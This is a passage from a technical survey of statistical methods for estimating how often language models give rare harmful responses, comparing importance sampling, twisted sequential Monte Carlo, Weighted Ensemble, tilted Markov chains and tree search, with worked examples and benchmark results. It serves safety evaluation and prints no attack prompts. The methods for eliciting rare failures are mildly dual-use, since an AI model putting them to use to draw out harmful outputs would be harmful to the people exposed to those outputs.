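With a wrong guide, the method is still correct on average, but most runs underestimate p. Suppose ψ is 0.0001 at A, 0.001 at B and 0.5 at C, which is ten times too high at A and somewhat too low at C. The first token is A in 62% of draws, B in 6% and C in 31%, and each has a weight of 1.589 × 10⁻⁴. If the second token comes from the target model, a failure has a weight of 10,000 under A, 1,000 under B and 2 under C. The average second weight is 0.628, and the product of the two averages is 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, which is exactly p. But most runs of 1,000 contain no failures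 under A or B, and they give about 8.0 × 10⁻⁵. An uneven importance-sampling proposal gives the same misleading estimate on this tree.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a way to check such estimates. The average logarithm of the estimate is never above log p, because a logarithm falls more for an underestimate than it rises for an equal overestimate. If the program instead includes one genuine failing response in the population and guarantees it a copy at every resampling step, the average logarithm is never below log p. If the two averages are close together, the estimates are good.

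These limits hold on average over many runs, so they are not sound bounds. The check is also hard to use for very rare failures, because the genuine failure has to be a random draw from the target model's failures, which takes 1/p plain samples on average. A harmful answer found by a search can't be used instead. With a yes-or-no judge, the lower limit is minus infinity if there is any chance of a zero estimate.

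### Training the guide when there are no failures to learn from

Zhao and colleagues train ψ with a method they call *contrastive twist learning*, which compares the openings of failing responses with the openings that the current guide favours. Each training step raises ψ on the first set and lowers it on the second, and training settles when the two sets have the same distribution. The training objective heavily penalises a guide for giving too little weight to openings that lead to failure, because a program that drops such an opening early cannot recover it.

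The first set requires failures. If they are common enough, the program can collect them by plain sampling and cut each one to every length. Otherwise it uses its own weighted samples, but an untrained guide finds few failures, so the guide learns little from these samples. *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) reports that learning becomes difficult when the desired outputs are unlikely under the original model.

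Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng introduced Adaptive Multilevel Twisted SMC in August 2026. It combines twist learning with the levels of splitting. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes it as using a classifier's score as a curriculum, training the guide towards samples with progressively higher scores.

The four levels of 0.01 show why a curriculum can help. Among 10,000 plain samples, almost certainly none would be failures, but about 100 would pass the first level, which is enough to start training the guide. Once the guide makes those responses common, responses that pass the second level are easier to find too, because about one in 100 of those that pass the first also passes the second. By the last level, the guide can train on failures that plain sampling would find only about once in 100 million draws. As with a trained proposal, the estimate stays unbiased if the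 program then freezes the guide and draws fresh samples.

The curriculum needs a score that rises before the failure occurs. Xun and colleagues argue that most real failures have no such score, since an agent either tries to break into a website or does not. They therefore left the multilevel method out of their benchmark, and they gave the methods they included only yes-or-no labels.

For the benchmark, Xun and colleagues sampled 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba, with each response limited to 50 tokens. From these they chose 21 pairs of a prompt and a behaviour, such as using profanity or mentioning goblins, in which the behaviour's probability ranged from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. They then measured how closely each method's failures matched the model's genuine ones.

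With these labels, contrastive twist learning did worse than a much simpler approach, which collects failures by plain sampling and trains a copy of the model to imitate them. At small budgets, both mostly missed the benchmark's requirement that at least 10% of samples show the behaviour. At larger budgets, twist learning produced failures that matched genuine ones less well than those the simpler approach produced with the same budget. The bad results came mostly from the rarest behaviours, for which the training methods found few examples. Xun and colleagues add that in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, training on genuine failures did at least as well as twist learning.

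The benchmark tests only one part of twisted sequential Monte Carlo, the use of the guide to choose tokens. It leaves out resampling because it requires a sampler that can compute the probability of any response, which is impractical once a program has copied and discarded partial responses. But Xun and colleagues found that samplers whose failures more closely matched the genuine ones gave more accurate importance-sampling estimates of p, so the weakness of the guides matters for estimation too.

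### Copying without a trained guide

*Weighted Ensemble* requires no training. Liu and colleagues adapted it from a method that Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other. Each of the N partial responses starts with a 1/N share of the total probability. The target model extends them all to a checkpoint, and the program sorts them into bins of similar responses. It then gives each occupied bin about the same number of copies and divides the bin's total probability equally among them. At the end, the estimate of p is the sum of the failing responses' shares.

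A bin that holds 1% of the probability can thus get as many copies as one that holds 90%. The target model generates all the tokens, so the method needs no ratios of path probabilities. The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins, but it is precise only if each bin groups responses with similar values of h, though those values need not be known. Liu and colleagues group early partial responses by the similarity of their activations, then switch to the judge's score once there is enough text to score.

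On the toy tree, this barely reduces the variance. With one bin for each first token and equal numbers of partial responses in each, their formula gives a variance of 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ per sample, compared with 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ for plain sampling. Two thirds of the remaining variance comes from whether any response happens to draw C. Reaching C takes a single step with a probability of 10⁻⁴, so there is no intermediate point at which to make copies.

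Liu and colleagues compared the methods on toxic stories from a model with 33 million parameters. Each run in the table used 14,336 samples, and the spread is the standard deviation between runs. The last column shows how many plain samples each sample is worth. Liu and colleagues report this figure only for Weighted Ensemble, and the figures for the other methods come from the same formula. The row for plain sampling is calculated from the reference value of p, 1.24 × 10⁻⁵.

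| Method | Average estimate | Spread | Runs that gave zero | Worth in plain samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% | 1 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.5% | 0.47 |
| Importance sampling with a tuned proposal | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.9% | 0.62 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random bins | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.18 |
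| Weighted Ensemble, toxicity score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 2.16 |

Only the last method beat plain sampling, and only by a factor of about two. Its row in the table shows the best of three versions in the main comparison that start with activations, and the weakest only matched plain sampling. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo found failures in most runs, but its weights varied so much that its estimates were less precise than those of plain sampling, which usually found none. A positive estimate is therefore not necessarily more informative than an estimate of zero.

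Liu and colleagues emphasise how close each average is to the reference. In the last row, the two differ by 4%. That closeness is partly luck, because with a spread of 2.00 × 10⁻⁵, an average over 40 runs has a standard error of about a quarter of p. The reference is also uncertain, since it comes from about a million plain samples that contained only 13 failures.

Their tests on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B also included twisted sequential Monte Carlo. For the request about illegal goods, it estimated zero in all five runs, although the reference p was 0.0025. Five runs of plain sampling with as many samples would have produced about 13 failures in total. For disinformation and for hate and harassment, its average estimates were 54% and 79% too low. In all three cases, its samples failed less often than the target model's own, so the guide appears to have steered responses away from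 failure.

Weighted Ensemble's estimates came within 14% to 26% of the reference on the same requests. For the two requests with p around 0.03, their spread was about the same as plain sampling would give, or larger. The clearest advantage was on illegal goods, where the spread was less than half that of plain sampling. With only five runs, these measurements of spread are rough.

### Changing complete responses one ending at a time

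A program can also start from a complete response and alter it repeatedly. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) cut a response at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and either accept the new version or keep the old one. The versions form a *Markov chain*, meaning that each depends only on the one before. Chemists use the same technique, called *transition path sampling*, to study rare changes in molecules.

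The rule for accepting a new version pushes the chain towards extreme values of a score φ. The chain samples from a *tilted* distribution,

P_λ(y) = P(y | x) × exp(−λφ(y)) / Z(λ),

where λ sets the strength and direction of the tilt, and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the score changes from φ to φ′, the program accepts the new version with probability exp(−λ(φ′ − φ)), or always if that exceeds 1. At λ = −0.5, for example, it accepts any increase in the score, and accepts a drop of four points 13.5% of the time.

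The path probabilities cancel out of this rule because the target model generates the new endings. The method therefore needs only text, and would work on a commercial model that lets the caller supply the start of a response.

To recover probabilities under the untilted model, Dorman and colleagues pool the samples from all the tilts and give each response the weight

w(y) = 1 / Σ [aⱼ × exp(−λⱼφ(y)) / Z(λⱼ)],

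where the sum runs over the tilts and aⱼ is the share of the samples that came from tilt j. The values of Z are unknown, but each is an average that the same pooled samples can estimate, so the program solves for all of them together. The technique is called *MBAR*, and it works only if neighbouring tilts produce overlapping sets of responses.

The test model was TinyStories-8M, which has 8 million parameters and writes children's stories. Every response was 100 tokens long and continued the same prompt. Dorman and colleagues studied two scores:

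- The *automated readability index* is 4.71 times the average number of characters per word, plus 0.5 times the average number of words per sentence, minus 21.43. A score of 14 corresponds to university-level text, which is a kind of failure for a model meant to write for children.
- The log-probability of the response shows how often the model produces unusually predictable or unpredictable text.

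They increased the tilt in ten stages in each direction, with 40,000 changes per chain at each stage. For each score, the program generated about 400 million tokens, as many as for the 4.2 million plain samples used for comparison. The tilted chains gave estimates for extreme scores at which plain sampling found few or no responses, and measured probability densities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling did. Their confidence intervals in these tails were also much narrower relative to the estimates.

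Successive versions in a chain share much of their text, so ordinary formulas would make the estimates look too precise. Dorman and colleagues discarded the first 10% of each chain and removed any tilt at which parallel chains disagreed too much. To calculate the intervals, they repeatedly resampled whole chains with replacement and recomputed the result.

Using only the first half of each chain changed some estimates in the tails by nearly their own size, so these estimates are probably right only to an order of magnitude. The changes were often as large as the half-width of the confidence interval, so the intervals leave out an error of similar size. Running longer chains would reduce this error, but running more chains would not remove it.

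Strongly tilted chains often got stuck. One response with a very high readability score repeated the syllable "ru" more than 50 times, and almost any new ending would have lowered the score, so the program kept rejecting changes. Early tokens are especially hard to change. In a 100-token response, a random cut replaces the fifth token only about 5% of the time, and it then also discards nearly all the text that produced the extreme score.

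The printed algorithm has a more serious problem with early tokens because it always keeps at least the first one. On the toy tree, a chain that starts with A can never reach C. Allowing cuts before the first token would make C reachable, but the chain would draw it in only one of every 10,000 such cuts.

Dorman and colleagues warn that the method does not work if the score is a yes-or-no verdict. A chain that has not yet failed accepts every harmless new ending, so until it finds a failure, it is no better than plain sampling. They suggest tilting towards a smoother substitute, such as the number of words that indicate unsafe text. The method would still estimate the probability of failure under the original verdict, but the chain would find failures faster only if the substitute score rises as responses get closer to failure.

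### The same methods for random prompts

Splitting also works when the prompt is random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses Wu and Hilton's setting of random prompts and a single target token. Its method, GA-AMLS, applies splitting to the model's final activations instead of its text. It raises the required score level by level and uses small random moves to make the copies differ. These moves follow a distribution fitted to real activations, so the estimate is biased if the fitted distribution doesn't match the real one. When the accuracy measure penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS was more accurate than the best earlier method on models with one and four layers, and about equal on a two-layer model. When the measure penalised underestimates much more, the earlier method could do better because it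 tends to overestimate. RareTrap, from Eshra and colleagues, lets both the prompt and the response vary, and uses sequential Monte Carlo to move through increasingly severe behaviour. It sets each level from the samples it already has and stops adding levels once the next one would reach the target. It also collects example prompts and responses at every level of severity.

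## When searching beats sampling, and when it does not

A search's lower bound includes only the probability of the failing branches it has reached. The accuracy of plain sampling depends on the total probability of failure, regardless of how many different responses share it. Which method does better therefore depends mostly on how many branches the failures are spread across.

### One branch or a trillion responses

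Suppose two models both have p = 10⁻⁴. In the first, nearly every failure begins with the same three tokens, and the judge marks that opening as a failure as soon as it appears. Once a search reaches the opening, its lower bound is close to p. In the second, 10¹² different responses fail, each with a path probability of 10⁻¹⁶. A search that finds a million of them gives a lower bound of 10⁻¹⁰, a millionth of the true value. It would have to find 5 × 10¹¹ to account for half of p.

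Plain sampling does equally well on both models. A million samples contain about 100 failures, whether the failures all start the same way or all start differently, so the relative error is 10%.

Cooper and colleagues use this limit to stop searches early when they can't succeed. Their beam search ends with at most 800 responses, so once the probability of its most likely opening falls below 1.25 × 10⁻⁶, the responses' total probability can't reach the required 0.001.

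To compare the two methods, suppose M failing branches share the failure probability p equally. A search in order of probability finds all of them once it has expanded every unfinished response with a path probability of at least p/M. Each level of the tree has at most M/p such responses, because their probabilities add up to at most 1. With a length cap of L, the search therefore takes at most LM/p forward passes. Sampling takes about 100/p responses for a relative error of 10%, or 100L/p passes if they run to full length. So if M is 100 or less, the search needs no more passes than sampling, whatever p and L are.

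This is a worst case. On code prompts, BEAVER needed only about a fiftieth of the corresponding limit at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. If the computation it needs kept growing at the measured rate, the break-even point for p = 10⁻⁴ would be between 25,000 and 200,000 branches, though this extrapolates to tolerances 10,000 to 100,000 times smaller. A perfect guide, which led straight to the failing branches, would raise the break-even point to about 100/p, or a million branches, above which sampling is more efficient however good the guide is.

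### Length and uncertainty per token

A trillion harmful responses is a plausible number, since ordinary text has that many alternatives within a paragraph. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor B of several models. They define the effective number of n-token responses as Bⁿ, which is the number of equally likely responses that would be as unpredictable as the model's real output. The table shows how many tokens it takes to reach a million and a trillion effective responses.

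| Branching factor | Tokens to reach 10⁶ | Tokens to reach 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 76 | 152 |
| 1.31 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 52 | 103 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 12 | 6 | 12 |

Training a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests lowers its branching factor, usually two- to fivefold. Yang and colleagues found that this training sometimes cut the branching factor at the start of a response from 12 to 1.2. Chat models are therefore much easier to search than the base models they come from. The branching factor tends to fall as a response goes on, but unexpected text in the context can raise it again. A model that has written a very unusual opening may therefore be less predictable than it is on average.

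Real responses vary in probability, which helps a search that can take the most probable ones first. Suppose a model enters a harmful branch with probability 10⁻⁴ and then chooses between two tokens at every step, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Every response in the branch is a failure, but the judge can recognise a failure only once the response is complete. The table shows how much probability a search collects from the million most probable responses in the branch.

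| Tokens after the opening | Share of the branch's probability | Lower bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 1.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 200 | 0.00011% | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

At 100 tokens, the bound is over a million times higher than it would be if the probability were divided equally among the effective number of responses. Doubling the length to 200 tokens cuts the bound by a factor of 10,000. A million samples give a relative error of 10% at all three lengths, although longer responses take more passes.

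*Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) measured this effect. Boyd, Showalter and colleagues estimated the probability that a given event first occurs exactly K steps ahead, for example that a customer's next review of a certain kind of product is the sixth from now. They compared beam search with importance sampling, giving both the same number of model runs. On three of four datasets, beam search's error rose much faster than importance sampling's as K grew. The exception, a record of which apps people open on their phones, was the most predictable of the four. When they raised the temperature on that dataset, beam search's error approached 100% and sampling's approached zero. On GPT-2, with K = 4 and a budget of around 1,000 runs, the median error was 82% for beam search and 13% for importance sampling.

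### What an early verdict saves

If failures are irreversible, a search only has to cover the tokens up to the point where the judge can decide. Suppose a forbidden term appears at the 20th token of a 200-token answer. At a branching factor of 1.31, there are effectively about 220 ways to write the first 20 tokens and 3 × 10²³ ways to write all 200. A search that can mark an opening as failed only has to consider the 220, because every continuation of a failed opening also fails.

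Sampling gains almost nothing from detecting failures before a response ends. The program can stop generating a response as soon as it fails, but when p is 10⁻⁴, on average 9,999 of every 10,000 responses don't fail and have to be generated in full.

Searching saves little when failures come late in the response. They often did in the two experiments where Nazeri and colleagues got a much higher lower limit on the failure probability from sampling than from searching.

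### When the judge is wrong

Let f be the share of harmless responses that the judge wrongly flags, and g the share of failures that it misses, with each response weighted by its probability. As the number of samples grows, the plain estimate approaches

p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f.

If p is 10⁻⁴, f is 10⁻³ and g is zero, the result is 1.1 × 10⁻³, which is 11 times too high, and drawing more samples reduces the variance but not this bias.

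An evaluator who knew f and g could solve for p. But to get p within 10%, the evaluator would have to know f to within 10⁻⁵, and measuring f that precisely takes about ten million responses already known to be harmless. Having people read the flagged responses is more practical. A million samples would produce about 1,100 flagged responses, of which 100 would be real failures. Human review removes the false alarms but doesn't find failures that the judge missed.

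The lower bound from a search is sound only for the probability that the judge flags a response, which can be higher than the true p. A guide can widen this gap by leading the search towards text that looks harmful, where the judge may make more mistakes. Judging more sequences also creates more chances for a false alarm. BOA, the program that looks for a single likely harmful response, judged an average of 9,726 sequences per prompt in its priority search. If the judge flagged one harmless sequence in 1,000, a search of that size would produce about ten false alarms, so it would almost certainly report a harmful response even for a model that never gives one.

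Judging a response early can make a mistake much larger. If the judge wrongly fails an opening with a path probability of 0.01, the bound rises by 0.01, which is 100 times the p in these examples. However, a search usually produces a short list of flagged branches with exact probabilities, so a person can read the branches and subtract the probabilities of those flagged by mistake.

Importance sampling has the same average error as plain sampling, but the error may not appear in a typical run. With the earlier proposal for the toy tree, which starts 60% of its responses with C, and a judge with f = 10⁻³, the average estimate is 1.1 × 10⁻³. But about 82% of 500-sample runs contain no false alarm under A or B, and most of those give an estimate near 8 × 10⁻⁵. False alarms there are rare but have large weights, because the target produces those harmless responses much more often than the proposal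 does. Methods that copy partial responses can also multiply the judge's mistakes if they use its score to decide what to copy.

Word lists can produce both kinds of error. In one failure from Nazeri and colleagues' Wi-Fi experiments, the model warns that breaking into a network is illegal and then lists packages for "network-related tasks". The response is counted as a failure because one of the packages is on the word list. A harmful answer that uses none of the listed terms would pass. Nazeri and colleagues don't report how often either error happens, and very low error rates are hard to establish for any judge. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate f is below 10⁻⁵, an evaluator would need about 300,000 harmless responses with no false alarms.

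Using a trained classifier to detect failures also requires choosing a threshold. When Wadhwa and colleagues raised the toxicity score that counts as a failure from 0.4 to 0.8 in an early test on 318 prompts, the number of prompts that BEAVER certified as risky on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 243 to 201. The result therefore depends on the threshold, and the test does not establish which threshold is right.

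A judge can also pass a response for the wrong reason. Wadhwa and colleagues looked at 164 chains of thought from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking in which the judge had accepted the draft code. In 80 of them, BEAVER certified the answer that followed as risky. In the cases they inspected from those 80, the judge had accepted the draft only because it stopped before the insecure line.

### Counting the full cost

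Two methods that use the same number of forward passes can take very different amounts of time. Software that runs language models normally stores intermediate results for text already processed, so each new pass handles only the latest token. A sampler follows one path at a time and can discard the stored results when the response ends, but a search that moves between thousands of partial responses has to keep the results for all of them or compute them again.

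Sampling can also avoid repeated work by saving the next-token probabilities at every node it visits. On the toy tree, a million samples would then take only four forward passes. The saving on a real model depends on how often responses overlap. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 trivia questions, and 30% to 50% of the shorter answers were duplicates. Long answers soon diverge, so saving the probabilities helps most on narrow trees, where searching already works well.

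Graphics processors are most efficient when they run many passes through the model together. Independent samples make this easy, and so does beam search, which extends all its partial responses at once. BEAVER expands one leaf at a time for each prompt, so Wadhwa and colleagues ran 32 prompts together. Each code or toxicity prompt took about two minutes, but with this batching all 300 prompts for a task took less than 25 minutes.

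BEAVER could also group the passes for a single prompt. It has to expand every unfinished response above the tolerance, so it could expand all those of the same length together. The order of expansion matters only if the search might run out of budget before it finishes.

Running the judge can take more compute than running the model. On the toxicity task, BEAVER added about six openings to the tree per forward pass and ran the classifier on each. Sampling 32-token responses with a judge that reads only finished text takes one judge call per 32 forward passes. The difference hardly matters if the judge is a word list, but it could determine whether searching or sampling is more efficient if the judge is a second language model.

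The total should also include the compute used to build a guide or proposal, divided by the number of prompts it serves. Nazeri and colleagues' method requires 128 example responses for each new prompt, while one setting of a steered model can serve hundreds of prompts.

Searching and importance sampling also need token probabilities. Wadhwa and colleagues say that BEAVER suits open-weight models and developers testing their own models, but not models that outsiders can reach only through an API. If a service returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, a search could follow those and count everything else as unresolved.

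### An error measure that rewards an estimate of zero

A comparison of search and sampling also depends on the measure of error. Fadeeva and colleagues prove a result about when beam search is more accurate than sampling. They want to measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much a model's possible answers differ from the one it gave. They average this difference over either M random samples or M beam search responses weighted by their probabilities.

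If the beam holds a share m of the total probability, its error is (1 − m) × |Δ|, where Δ is the gap between the average inside the beam and the average outside it. The typical error from sampling M responses is σ/√M, where σ is the standard deviation of a single sample. Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that beam search is always better when m is above 1 − 1/(2√M), which is 84% for ten responses. They report that 22.7% of the trivia questions met this condition.

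That threshold is too low, because the proof uses the largest possible value of σ where it needs the smallest. For a given m and Δ, σ can be as small as |Δ|√(m(1 − m)). Beam search is then certain to be better only if m is above M/(M + 1), which is 91% for ten responses. Fewer questions would meet this higher threshold.

Their measure, the mean squared error, also gives misleading results when failures are rare. A beam with no failures gives an estimate of zero, which is off by p. The typical error from M samples is √(p(1 − p)/M), which is larger than p whenever M is below about 1/p. For p = 10⁻⁴, an estimate of zero therefore counts as more accurate than sampling with up to 9,998 samples, even if the zero was produced without running the model.

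### Resolving part of the tree and sampling the rest

An evaluator can use a search for the probable branches and sampling for everything else. Let F be the total probability of the failures that the search has found, and U the unresolved mass, including any branches that the program has pruned. The program then repeats three steps N times:

1. It picks an unresolved branch at random, in proportion to its path probability.
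2. It lets the model complete the response as usual.
3. It asks the judge for a verdict.

If a share s of these samples fail, the estimate is

p̂ = F + U × s.

The failures that the search has not found have a total probability of R = p − F. Each sample therefore fails with probability R/U, so the estimate is unbiased and its variance is R(U − R)/N. The number of samples needed for a relative error r is

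N = R(U − R) / (r²p²).

On the toy tree, expanding the root and A gives F = 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ and U = 0.01, leaving R = 8.99 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching a relative error of 10% then takes about 8,900 samples instead of 1.0 million. The table compares other choices.

| Nodes expanded | Failures found (F) | Unresolved mass (U) | Samples for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1.0 million |
| Root and C | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.9999 | 199,000 |
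| Root and A | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 8,900 |
| Root, A and B | 1.98 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0001 | 16 |

Expanding A finds only 10% of p, but it saves far more samples than expanding C, which finds 80%. After expanding A, we can exclude 99% of the model's ordinary responses from sampling, whereas after expanding C we still have to sample from almost all of them. Searching the most probable responses first is therefore useful for rare failures even when the search finds hardly any of them.

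The evaluator can save more by fixing how many samples come from each unresolved branch. After expanding the root and A, dividing the samples between B and C in proportion to their probabilities reduces the total needed from 8,900 to about 2,600. The best division takes 11% of the samples from C and needs about 1,250 in total, but finding it requires a rough idea of the failure rate in each branch.

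Combining search with sampling also tightens confidence limits. The evaluator computes a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share s, multiplies both ends by U and adds F. With U = 0.01, 10,000 samples without a failure give an upper limit of F + 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ without the search.

On a real model, how much searching reduces the number of samples needed depends on how much probability the search resolves. With decoding settings close to those that developers recommend, BEAVER left an average probability of 0.011 unresolved on code prompts after about 300 passes. For a prompt with that much unresolved probability and p = 10⁻⁴, estimating p with a relative error of 10% would take at most 11,000 samples. At temperature 1, the average unresolved probability was about 0.25, which would reduce the number of samples only by a factor of four.

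The saving can shrink further when a refusal can be worded in many ways, but it does not always. After a distilled DeepSeek-R1 had decided to refuse, BEAVER certified 45 of 103 answers as safe. In those 45 cases, at most 0.1 of the probability was unresolved, so sampling would need at most a tenth as many responses.

The search can't raise the variance per sample, since R is at most p and U − R is at most 1 − p. But it uses passes that could have gone to sampling, so at a fixed budget the combination can still do worse than sampling alone if the search resolves too little.

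Boyd and colleagues tested a method of this kind, which adds up the probabilities of the sequences found by a beam search and estimates the rest by importance sampling. To avoid counting any sequence twice, the method keeps the beam search's tree, sets the probability of every counted sequence to zero and rescales the others. At each level of the tree, it ranks the candidates by probability and splits the list where the two parts have the smallest combined variance. It keeps the more probable part and leaves the rest for sampling.

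This hybrid had a lower median error than either beam search or importance sampling with the same number of model runs, on all four datasets and at every K from 3 to 11. The models were small, with vocabularies of 29 to 98 items. The task was also easier than finding harmful answers, because the question determines which items may appear at each step. For harmful answers, the evaluator would have to sample the rest from the target model or from a less safe version of it.

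Resolving the probable branches also removes some of the largest importance weights. The earlier proposal for the toy tree needed about 500,000 samples for a relative error of 10%. If the program first expands the root and A, the same proposal needs only about 4,000 samples for the rest.

### Sampling without repeats

*Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) combines searching and sampling in one method that draws k different responses at random. In principle, the method adds independent random noise to the logarithm of every response's probability and keeps the k responses with the highest totals. If the noise follows a *Gumbel distribution*, the result is exactly a random sample without replacement.

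The program can avoid listing every response because the highest total below any node follows a known distribution that depends only on the node's path probability. It draws this value at the root and passes it down, adjusting the children's values so that the highest one equals the parent's. At each level it keeps the k nodes with the highest values, as in beam search. This takes about as many forward passes as drawing k ordinary samples.

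Each response then needs a weight, because likely responses are more likely to be in the sample. If c is the exponential of the highest total that missed the cut, the weight is

w(y) = P(y | x) / (1 − exp(−P(y | x)/c)),

and the sum of the weights of the failing responses is an unbiased estimate of p. When a response is much more probable than c, its weight is almost exactly its path probability, as in a search. When it is much less probable, its weight is close to c whatever its probability, as in plain sampling, where every response counts equally.

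Kool and colleagues tested the method on a translation model. For each of three sentences, they used up to 250 translations to estimate the average quality of its translations. The unbiased estimate varied a lot between runs. Dividing by the sum of all the weights made it steadier but introduced a small bias. This normalized estimate varied less than the one from plain sampling at temperatures below 0.5, and about as much at 0.5. Boyd and colleagues suggest that sampling without replacement could improve their own importance sampling.

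Searching helps with rare failures by not drawing the same harmless response over and over. If a model gives one fixed refusal 99% of the time, a search that collects 10,000 different responses finds that refusal once and 9,999 other responses. Plain sampling would need about a million draws to produce that many others. But if the model words its refusal differently every time, plain sampling hardly ever repeats a response, and the two methods give almost the same sample.
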